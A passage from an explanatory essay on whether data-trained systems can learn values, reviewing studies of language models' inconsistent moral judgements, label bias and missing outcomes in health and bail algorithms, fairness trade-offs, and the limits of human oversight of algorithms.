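Testing how a model weighs considerations is harder, because people disagree about the right weights. Researchers often look instead for changes in judgement that no reasonable weighting could justify. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Zhu and Lazar also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions.

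In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if betraying a friend is worse than humiliating a stranger, and humiliating a stranger is worse than mocking a ritual, then betraying the friend must be worse than mocking the ritual. If a model's choices are not transitive, no ranking can explain them.

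The researchers used seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restriction of liberty and violation of sanctity. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions and had to choose the morally worse one by answering "1" or "2". The seven kinds make 21 pairs. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets across the five models. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each number rather than collecting repeated answers. They then applied three standards.

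| Standard | What it requires of the 21 choices | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | the model favours the worse act in the ranking with a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | the same, with at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | the probabilities could come from drawing one of several rankings each time | 13 of 60 |

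The mixture standard allows for a model that represents several moral outlooks. It still sets limits, one of which is that for any acts x, y and z,

P(x worse than y) + P(y worse than z) − P(x worse than z) ≤ 1

Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time. The left side is then 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which exceeds the limit. Every ranking in which x is worse than y and y is worse than z also has x worse than z, so no mixture of rankings could produce these judgments.

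The failure of 24 sets to fit even a loose ranking is only weak evidence against the models, because choices rarely fit a ranking by chance. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to choose one act from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking of seven acts. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a ranking about once in 416 attempts, while the models produced one in 60% of the sets. The 90% standard is strict. Participants in the kidney experiments fell slightly short of it, on average, in the controversial pairs, and that would not be a good reason to conclude that they had no moral values.

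The effect of presentation order is more troubling, because no moral theory makes the wrongness of an act depend on whether it is described first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or whether there was one at all. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in the original order and the second least serious in reverse.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, much of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious, which is much as most people rank them. But for three of these four models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call this order an artefact and warn that the common practice of averaging can hide instability.

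Averaging over both orders is plausibly a sensible way to remove a preference for whichever option comes first, and what remains may be a real tendency. But a user who asks once gets the answer for only one order. The agreement about physical harm is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the descriptions of physical harm were more severe than those of disloyalty at every level of severity.

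The study's main limitation is that the models had to choose immediately, with their reasoning modes switched off. Other research has found that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer after working through both sides, and a good test of moral reasoning should let models think before they choose.

### Choosing in a working role

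Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what models do when given a job. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. In the others, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to answer a question about a financial company's data policy or only send a link.

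The researchers did not say which choice was right. They required only that the choices form a coherent pattern, which they measured in four ways:

- Stability (S) is high if rewording the scenario without changing any relevant fact leaves the choices the same.
- Monotonicity (M) is high if the choices do not swing back and forth as the stakes rise, for instance from a contained leak to a poisoned school.
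- Decisiveness (D) is high if the model usually makes the same choice in the same situation. If p is the share of runs in which it takes a given action, D is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of stakes. It is 0 if p is always 0.5, and 0.64 if p is always 0.9.
- Pareto viability (P) is high if the model takes the better option once everyone involved prefers it and the relevant authorities permit it. If c is the share of such cases it gets right, P is 2c − 1.

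The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as zero, so failing completely on any measure brings the score to zero. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each of the nine models went through 10,500 trials.

No model did well on everything. At one level of stakes, rewording shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking an action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Success in one scenario did not carry over to others either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policy.

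Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three scenarios, which they present as a demonstration of the method. They also leave open why the choices vary. A model might have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, or it might have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. Saying that the model has moral knowledge but applies it unreliably would make sense only in the first case.

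A high score would not establish moral knowledge. A model that always took the same action would fail, because its Pareto viability would be zero. But a short program could get full marks on the chemical leak case by following any clear permission or prohibition and otherwise doing whatever the engineer asked. Several smaller models behaved much like this, siding with the engineer whatever the stakes, and Llama 3.3 scored 1.00. The researchers intended to reward consistency without judging its content, so the test can reveal inconsistent judgement but not whether consistent judgement is moral.

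### What readers think of the advice

Surveys of readers are much more favourable to the models. Dillion and colleagues (2025), as reported by Zhu and Lazar, found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

Such ratings are useful evidence about performance, since readers can tell whether advice is clear, considerate and relevant to the question, but not whether the model would have advised the opposite if they had put the question differently. Lazar warns that irrelevant features, such as the length of an answer, often sway human raters. Scientific American reports that Terwiesch, who co-wrote another study of AI moral advice, similarly thinks the appeal of such advice is hard to separate from how the model delivers it.

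Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people normally produce language to express what they think and feel, so fluent and responsive text suggests a mind behind it, much as a pattern in a cloud can suggest a face. They call this "linguistic pareidolia". They add that the impression may sometimes be correct, but it is weak evidence of the abilities that people attribute to the system.

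### The missing human comparison

Few of these studies show how experts would do under the same conditions. The philosophers who wrote rubrics for MoReBench, for example, did not have to rewrite them after reading a sad story or judge the same dilemma in five wordings. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that question order and wording also affect people's moral judgements, and that researchers have not settled whether models are affected more. They also cite studies in which human choices, including moral ones, were transitive once the analysis allowed for some variation.

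Lazar considers the objection that tests of coherence hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. He replies that safeguards such as accountability and other people's reactions keep human inconsistency in check, and that human limits need not set the standard for AI. These are good reasons to want more coherent models, but they do not help decide whether a model lacks moral knowledge, because many people might lack it by the same standard.

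A fairer comparison would look at which cases produce the inconsistencies. Participants in the kidney experiments wavered mostly between patients with similar claims. If models also changed their answers only in close cases, order effects would suggest ordinary uncertainty. Changing answers in cases that almost everyone finds obvious would be a more serious failure.

### What this means for learning values from data

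The evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim that data cannot teach values, namely that a program cannot even learn from text what people regard as morally relevant. Zhu and Lazar's 89% may be too generous, but the large models' ordinary analyses also met around 70% of the philosophers' criteria before anyone made those criteria easier, and nobody had written a list of considerations for each dilemma into these models.

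Hume could accept this result, because a model's list could simply be an accurate description of what people say matters.

The evidence on weighing moral considerations is less favourable to learning from data, but it does not show that the problem is permanent. Texts contain many incompatible weightings of loyalty, honesty and harm, so different wordings might well bring out different ones. Further training seems to help. Lazar describes a test in which he and two colleagues made statements gradually better or worse in some respect, for example by increasing a benefit, and checked whether a model's preferences changed accordingly. A model without post-training scored 10% for coherence, while the best post-trained models scored 70% to 80%. These models were more coherent on subjects closer to their post-training. Post-training also relies on data, but someone has to choose which answers it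 rewards.

Good reasoning in text is even weaker evidence of what a model will do. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, explicit instructions did not stop models from favouring some groups over others. Whatever those models had learned about fairness did not fully control their choices.

### Tests that would separate these abilities

For listing, researchers could add the mismatched rubrics described above and have people check the judge's decisions. They also need cases unlike anything in the training text. Haas and colleagues propose one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that depends on familiar discussions should do worse on such cases than on standard dilemmas of similar difficulty.

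A test of whether a model weighs moral considerations should change both relevant and irrelevant details in the same scenario. May gives the example that lying to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday instead of a Tuesday. A model that gives generic advice would reach the same verdict with or without the party, and one that is sensitive to irrelevant details might change its verdict with the day. Researchers could also test the model's own explanation. For example, if the explanation treats a friend's reliance on a promise as decisive, they could remove that reliance and see whether the verdict changes. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes a related test that challenges individual steps of a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation of reasoning should fail when challenged.

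To test whether moral considerations affect what a model does, researchers would have to give it a task that doesn't ask about ethics. For example, they could give it access to someone's calendar and messages and tell it to accept every well-paid shift. One message would show that the person had promised to help a friend move on the day of a shift. A model that condemns broken promises when asked, but accepts the shift without mentioning the friend, has learned to discuss the duty to keep promises without applying it. Researchers should give human assistants the same task, because some would probably accept the shift too.

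## Whether the facts that matter to a social decision get into the data

A model that weighed every moral consideration well would still need the facts of the case. The welfare office's program receives the amount of a deposit but no record of the funeral that explains it, and nothing in its score shows that information is missing. Such gaps can arise because the label measures the wrong thing, some outcomes are never discovered, the record omits what shaped a person's life, or the categories come from a different place. More data can help with some of these problems, but for others, more data of the same kind does nothing or makes them worse.

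### Cost in place of need

Many large American health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes one widely used algorithm that gave every patient a risk score. Patients in the 97th percentile or above automatically became candidates, and doctors advised on those between the 55th and 96th.

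The programmes were for people in great need of care, but medical records don't measure need directly, so the algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs. This seemed reasonable, since sicker people tend to cost more, and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among those with very high scores, the Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than the white patients.

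The gap arose because Black patients with the same illnesses received less care, so less money was spent on them. Suppose two patients have the same three chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $8,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly would still rank the first patient above the second.

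To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on data from more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, and this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes that measure as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

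So this loss of context could largely be repaired with data the health systems already held. Diagnoses are an imperfect yardstick too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer of them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Somebody found the fault by comparing the label with the programme's purpose.

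### When extra data make a proxy worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a poor label, giving it more facts about each person can make its predictions of the true outcome worse.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed district. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the district has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. Yet heavier policing makes another arrest more likely. Adding the district to a model that predicts arrests therefore raises this person's score, when a score meant to measure offending should go down.

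In general, if a feature rises with the proxy but falls with the real goal, or the reverse, among people who are alike in all the model's other features, developers should leave it out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this reduces the mean squared error on the real goal for models that are linear in that feature. If the proxy differs from the real goal only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

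They tested this on the synthetic health data that Obermeyer's team had released, which resemble the real data. Both of their models predicted costs. The larger used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographic details, and the smaller used only the 128 that described current health. For every size of programme, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

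Nobody can run the same check on arrests, because no dataset records all offences. The researchers took 25,918 felony arrests from an American county and simulated the offending. The model that did better depended on how they assumed neighbourhood and offending were linked. A developer therefore needs some account of how arrests come about, which more arrest records cannot provide.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

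The welfare office finds out whether an application contains an error only if somebody investigates it, so the true label is missing for every application that nobody investigated. Researchers usually illustrate this problem with bail, the conditional release of a defendant before trial. If a judge refuses bail, the defendant is brought to court from custody, and nobody learns whether he would have come on his own.

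Computer scientists have called this the selective labels problem since 2017. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on the observed outcomes estimates what happens to the kind of people earlier decision-makers selected, not to people in general, though its users think it applies more broadly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is pervasive beyond criminal justice because so many decisions screen people in or out. For example, staff at a child-protection hotline learn the outcomes only of the calls they pursue.

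Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of the 70 (10%) miss their court date. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 30 detained defendants would have missed theirs. A million more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants who had been denied bail failed to appear. The paper also treated the outcome as unknown for defendants who had not paid their bail in full, 99.3% of whom appeared, typically because they were in detention. Whether a court learns how a defendant behaves after release therefore depends partly on whether he has money.

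The researchers compared five ways of treating the unknown outcomes, each with three types of model.

| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded "appeared" | All these defendants would have come if released |
| Change the record to "failed to appear" | None of them would have come |
| Leave these defendants out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
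| Leave them out, and give more weight to known cases of a kind that is rarely observed | Every defendant had some chance of release, and the data include everything that influenced the decision |
| Fill in the outcomes of the most similar known cases | Defendants who look similar in the data behave similarly |

The first treatment trains a model to rate the people judges trusted least as the safest, and the second builds in the assumption that judges were right every time they detained someone. The choice of treatment changed the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did.

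Ordinary testing cannot show which treatment is best, because the test cases are missing the same outcomes. On the known cases, all fifteen combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A court that looked only at these scores would have little basis for choosing between models that treat the remaining defendants quite differently.

Experts' decisions can fill part of the gap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) presents a method that combines observed outcomes with information from decisions on which experts are consistent. In simulations of the hotline problem, the method gave the best results except where it is known to fail. It needs to be used with care because experts may also agree because they share a prejudice.

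A direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. The welfare office could investigate 50 applications picked at random from those it would otherwise let through, to learn how many errors its screening misses. Somebody would have to decide whether that knowledge justifies searching the bank statements of 50 households that nobody suspects. The equivalent experiment for bail would mean releasing some defendants whom judges wanted to detain.

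### What 12,942 variables left out

Prediction sometimes fails even when the outcomes are known and the records are excellent. The best evidence comes from a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children, visited homes, and gave the children psychological tests.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction from the home, and whether the main carer had been laid off. They were given the outcomes for half of the families to train their models. The organisers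 withheld the outcomes for the other half and used part of them for the final scoring. Because 160 teams attempted the same task with whatever methods they liked, a poor result would be hard to blame on one team or technique.

The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − training average)²

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and predicting the training average for every child gives an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means the typical error was still 90% (√0.81) as large as it would have been if every child were given the average.

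A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also more similar to one another than to the actual outcomes. For events such as eviction, the large errors were for the families who experienced the event, whom an agency would most want to find.

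The contest covered six self-reported outcomes in one survey, and predictability may differ for other outcomes, shorter periods or other data. Its results are still strong evidence against the assumption that a detailed file on a person must contain the facts that decide their future.

To find out what the file had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. They explain the errors by splitting them into two parts:

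average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose two children have identical entries in all 12,942 columns, but one has a grade average of 3.5 and the other 1.5. The best possible prediction for both is 2.5, which is wrong by 1 each time, so the irreducible squared error is 1. If the model predicts 2.9, the squared errors are 0.36 and 1.96, with an average of 1.16. The additional 0.16 is learning error, which a better method or data from more families could remove.

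The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error, one of which was events that happened after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood in a stable family until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles did his schooling online for one term in the basement, where he played video games, and reported a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother ended the arrangement.

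Other facts existed in time to be recorded, but nobody had asked about them. Lola, for example, did much better than the model predicted. When her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grandparents also provided an address that let her enrol in a better school.

Finally, some answers were too coarse. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest option on the form. In the interview she described being ignored, fighting with her mother and being put out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from a child whose relationship with her mother was merely distant.

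In these cases, collecting more data could mean studying more families or asking more questions. Studying more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking more questions could reduce irreducible error, but it would also multiply the combinations that a model has to learn about. A model with 1,000 features has 500,500 quantities to estimate even if it includes only the features themselves and the interactions between pairs, and studies of this kind seldom follow more than a few thousand people. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

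The stories are explanations after the fact, and 40 families are too few to measure how much each source contributes. Also, not all social decisions involve a six-year forecast. Nobody could have found out when Bella was 9 that her father would die, but the funeral deposit had already been made when the office scored the application, so the office could have learned about it with one telephone call.

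### Categories from somewhere else

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes another way to lose context. Computer scientists work by abstraction, describing a problem by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest, so that the same solution will work elsewhere. The paper names five "traps" this creates for people trying to build fair systems. The most relevant here is the portability trap, the failure to see that a system designed for one social setting may be misleading or harmful in another.

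Suppose the welfare office lends its model to a farming region. In the city, two unrelated adults at one address were often an undeclared couple, so the model learned to flag shared addresses. But in the farming region, employers house seasonal workers together. A record of two adults at one address is accurate in both places but means something different in each.

Retraining on local cases would correct part of this, because the model would learn that shared addresses predict fewer errors in the new region. But if some workers do live as couples, the model would need to distinguish them from the others, and the form has no column for the kind of household. More cases recorded on the same form would not supply that information, so somebody who knows the region has to propose a new column.

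The other traps show that the setting includes more than the applicants. In the framing trap, developers study the model but leave out the people who act on its scores, such as inspectors who ignore low ones. In the ripple effect trap, they overlook that a new system changes how people behave. Applicants who hear that round figures attract attention may stop reporting them, which would make the old data out of date. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a contested idea such as fairness, and the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a technology.

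The paper's analysis is conceptual, so it does not establish how often these mistakes occur or how much harm they do. Before relying on a model from elsewhere, an office can still test the paper's advice by running the model on local cases with known outcomes and asking local staff to explain the errors.

### A choice that better records would leave

Even after the office repairs its labels, fills in the missing outcomes and revises its categories, it can face a conflict between ways of being fair, like the one over the COMPAS risk scores. Suppose it has two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 applications contain a serious error, and in group B, 200 do. In both groups, 80% of the model's flags are correct, and it finds 80% of the errors.

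| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Errors flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correct applications flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of errors found | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of correct applications wrongly flagged** | **20%** | **5%** |

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the last row has to differ. Let p be the share of applications with errors, v the share of flags that are right, and t the share of errors found. Then

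false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is right or the model finds no errors.

In the same period Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They start from calibration, which requires, for example, that 30% of the applications scored 0.3 really contain an error. The scores in each group then add up to its number of errors. Suppose we also want applications with errors to have the same average score, h, in both groups, and correct ones to have the same average score, l. This gives two equations:

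500h + 500l = 500
200h + 800l = 200

The first simplifies to h + l = 1 and the second to h + 4l = 1. Both hold only if l is 0 and h is 1, meaning the model never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the three requirements are compatible only when the groups have equal shares of errors.

The office could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly flagging 160 people in group B instead of 40. Both rates would then be 20%, but only half of the flags in group B would be right. Applicants there could object that a flag against them is less likely to be right than a flag against somebody in group A. Alternatively, the office could flag fewer people in group A and miss more of the errors there.

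Better prediction reduces the conflict. If 95% of flags were right and the model found 95% of errors, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4, although the ratio would still be four to one. The Fragile Families results suggest that, for many outcomes, prediction is unlikely to become accurate enough to close the gap completely. The figures of 500 and 200 also need checking, because an office that has investigated group A more thoroughly will have found more errors there.

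No quantity of records can show whether an equal chance of being wrongly investigated matters more than having a flag mean the same thing for everyone. That depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to an investigation, it harms the people wrongly flagged. If it leads to a place on a care programme, the sick people the model misses lose most, and the equal 80% detection rates deserve more attention. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* makes the related point that the harm from errors in medicine differs between contexts.

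This is a practical case of the gap between "is" and "ought", and data scientists disagree about who should bridge it. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) describes one camp that wants scientists to report facts and leave values to policymakers, and another that considers facts and values inseparable. The first camp would give the managers the table and let them decide, while the second would reply that whoever chose its rows had already influenced the decision.

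### Seeing which facts count

Even a complete file could fail if nobody saw what was important in it. Joris Graff develops a philosophical version of this worry in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024). He draws on Aristotelian philosophers, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that moral competence requires moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. The relevance of one feature depends on the others. A friend's silence, for example, may be tactful at a funeral but cowardly at a disciplinary hearing. Nobody can therefore write this skill down in full.

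Graff concludes that systems with fixed rules are too rigid to have this sensitivity. His argument about systems that learn from examples starts from the premise that examples never determine a single way to continue, as the promise with its three competing rules showed. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2, writes the series correctly up to 1,000, and then continues 1,004, 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. People mostly agree on how to continue because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, with similar needs, reactions and practices. Graff argues that a machine without this background risks generalising from moral examples in ways that people would find wrong.

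The argument identifies a risk, and experiments can help show whether it materialises. A language model learns from an enormous number of texts by people who share a form of life, and those texts may convey enough of their reactions to lead it to generalise as people would. The models that captured most of the philosophers' considerations for unfamiliar dilemmas are some evidence for this. But the models whose choices changed with the order of the options support Graff's argument, since people who share a practice would usually recognise that the order is irrelevant.

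Stenseke shares this concern with practice but is more hopeful, arguing in a thesis on moral machines that developers should build them from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate. Graff also allows that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity plays a smaller part. Checking whether declared rent exceeds declared income seems to be such an area, but the same office also has to decide whether to believe a family's explanation, which seems to require more sensitivity.

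### Richer records and thin files

Defenders of data-driven decisions can fairly say that many of these examples involve poor data, not the limits of data. In the health-cost study, for example, using a different label removed most of the measured bias. Software can help with such repairs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool for comparing possible labels, and reports a test on 1,024 patients, only 3% of those available. People still had to supply the labels to compare, which were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

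Records are also growing richer. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish registers covering the health, work, income and addresses of about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years better than the methods they compared it with. Lundberg and colleagues see such data as an opportunity but warn that administrative records may contain facts that are less useful than those in surveys. They say it is an open question how well such records can predict life outcomes. Death is also an unusually clear outcome to record, unlike need or suspicion.

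Written text may include facts that database columns leave out. Tobias Wolfram reported in 2025 that language models could predict British children's later education from short essays they had written at age 11, about as well as teachers' assessments could. A language model given case notes could use the words "deposit from sister, for funeral", and it would discount "no foot problems" if the notes mentioned an amputation.

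But someone must first have asked about the deposit and written down the answer. Case notes contain what a busy official thought worth recording, in that official's words, and the applicant may never have seen the notes. If officials write "evasive" more readily about some groups than others, that habit enters the model's data along with the facts. More detailed text about each defendant also doesn't show what those held in custody would have done if released.

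Human officials often have no more information than the program. A staff member with a few minutes for each application sees roughly the same entries. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be hard to predict for people and algorithms alike, and no teacher could have foreseen what happened to Bella. An official has the advantage of being able to ask a question that was not on the form, but this doesn't help applicants if the official never has time to ask it.

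Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check three things before they adopt a complex model to predict a life outcome: whether it is accurate enough for the purpose, whether it beats a simple model or an expert, and whether any improvement justifies the cost. Families may also lose privacy, and the organisers of the Challenge withheld genetic and geographic data to protect it. To learn about Lola's neighbour, researchers would have to ask in a survey who gets each child ready for school. A welfare office could ask every applicant this, and its predictions might improve slightly, but it would have to pry into thousands of homes to find the few where the answer made a difference.

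## Whether human institutions supply what the data lack

A welfare office can hardly ask every family which person gets the children ready for school, but an official who doubts one application can call the applicant. Supporters of non-technical remedies rely on people to find such facts, and on courts and public bodies to correct officials who miss them. Governments and companies have tried several of these remedies on systems in use, with very uneven results.

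### People who check the output

The most common safeguard is a person who reviews the system's output before it takes effect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for such a person. Some only restrict decisions made solely by a machine, so an agency can comply by having somebody click "approve". Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the system, understands how it works and weighs other information. None of them gives a standard for judging whether oversight is meaningful.

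Green objects that all these policies assume people can oversee these programs effectively, while most of the research suggests they can't. People often defer to automated advice even when they have evidence against it, and this tendency, called automation bias, persists after training. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations of a program's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. When people overrule a program, they often overrule good advice. Green concludes that a reviewer can make a faulty system look safe, and that blame for its errors then falls on a frontline employee with little power to change it. He also cites one favourable case, in which staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors.

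*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether human reviewers stop discrimination. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. Some professionals chose without advice. Others had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

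The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. They didn't follow either closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the program graded that applicant two steps higher, but this was enough to change the results. Professionals who chose alone favoured women, those with the fair program favoured neither sex, and those with the generic program favoured men. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with a program as without one. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

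The experiment is weaker evidence about whether reviewers can supply missing context, because the professionals saw only the six characteristics that the generic program also used. In later interviews, some said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, which they could not do in the experiment. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which is a reason to doubt oversight inside a company.

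Studies of recruitment show that people can reduce a system's bias but can also adopt it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored candidate selection for gender fairness, with higher scores for fairer results. A program's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' picks from those recommendations scored 0.791, so review removed some but not all of the bias. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand scored 0.813. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then also searched by hand, which suggests that seeing the recommendations helped their later search. In an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI advice selected candidates across racial groups at equal rates, but people advised by a race-biased system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

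The way organisations arrange the review may partly explain this. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that even a competent reviewer's oversight depends on which outputs reach them. Reviewers may also focus on the wrong outputs among those they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

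Working conditions matter too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked staff of civil-society organisations to examine the official register entry for Avola, a program that advises caseworkers. The entry stressed that the caseworker has the final say, but one participant observed that it could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. It is easier to agree with Avola when time is short and disagreeing may mean writing a justification for quality-assurance staff to check.

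Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will nevertheless require human oversight of high-risk systems to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. For AI built into regulated products, it is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

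It will be hard to tell whether reviewers are fulfilling this duty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 covers rights as well as accuracy, so a reviewer of a hiring program would have to consider discrimination law as well as the developer's statistical measure of fairness. European discrimination law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition, and without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that a reviewer relied on the program too much. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight, and the postponement leaves time to run some.

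### Judges and risk scores

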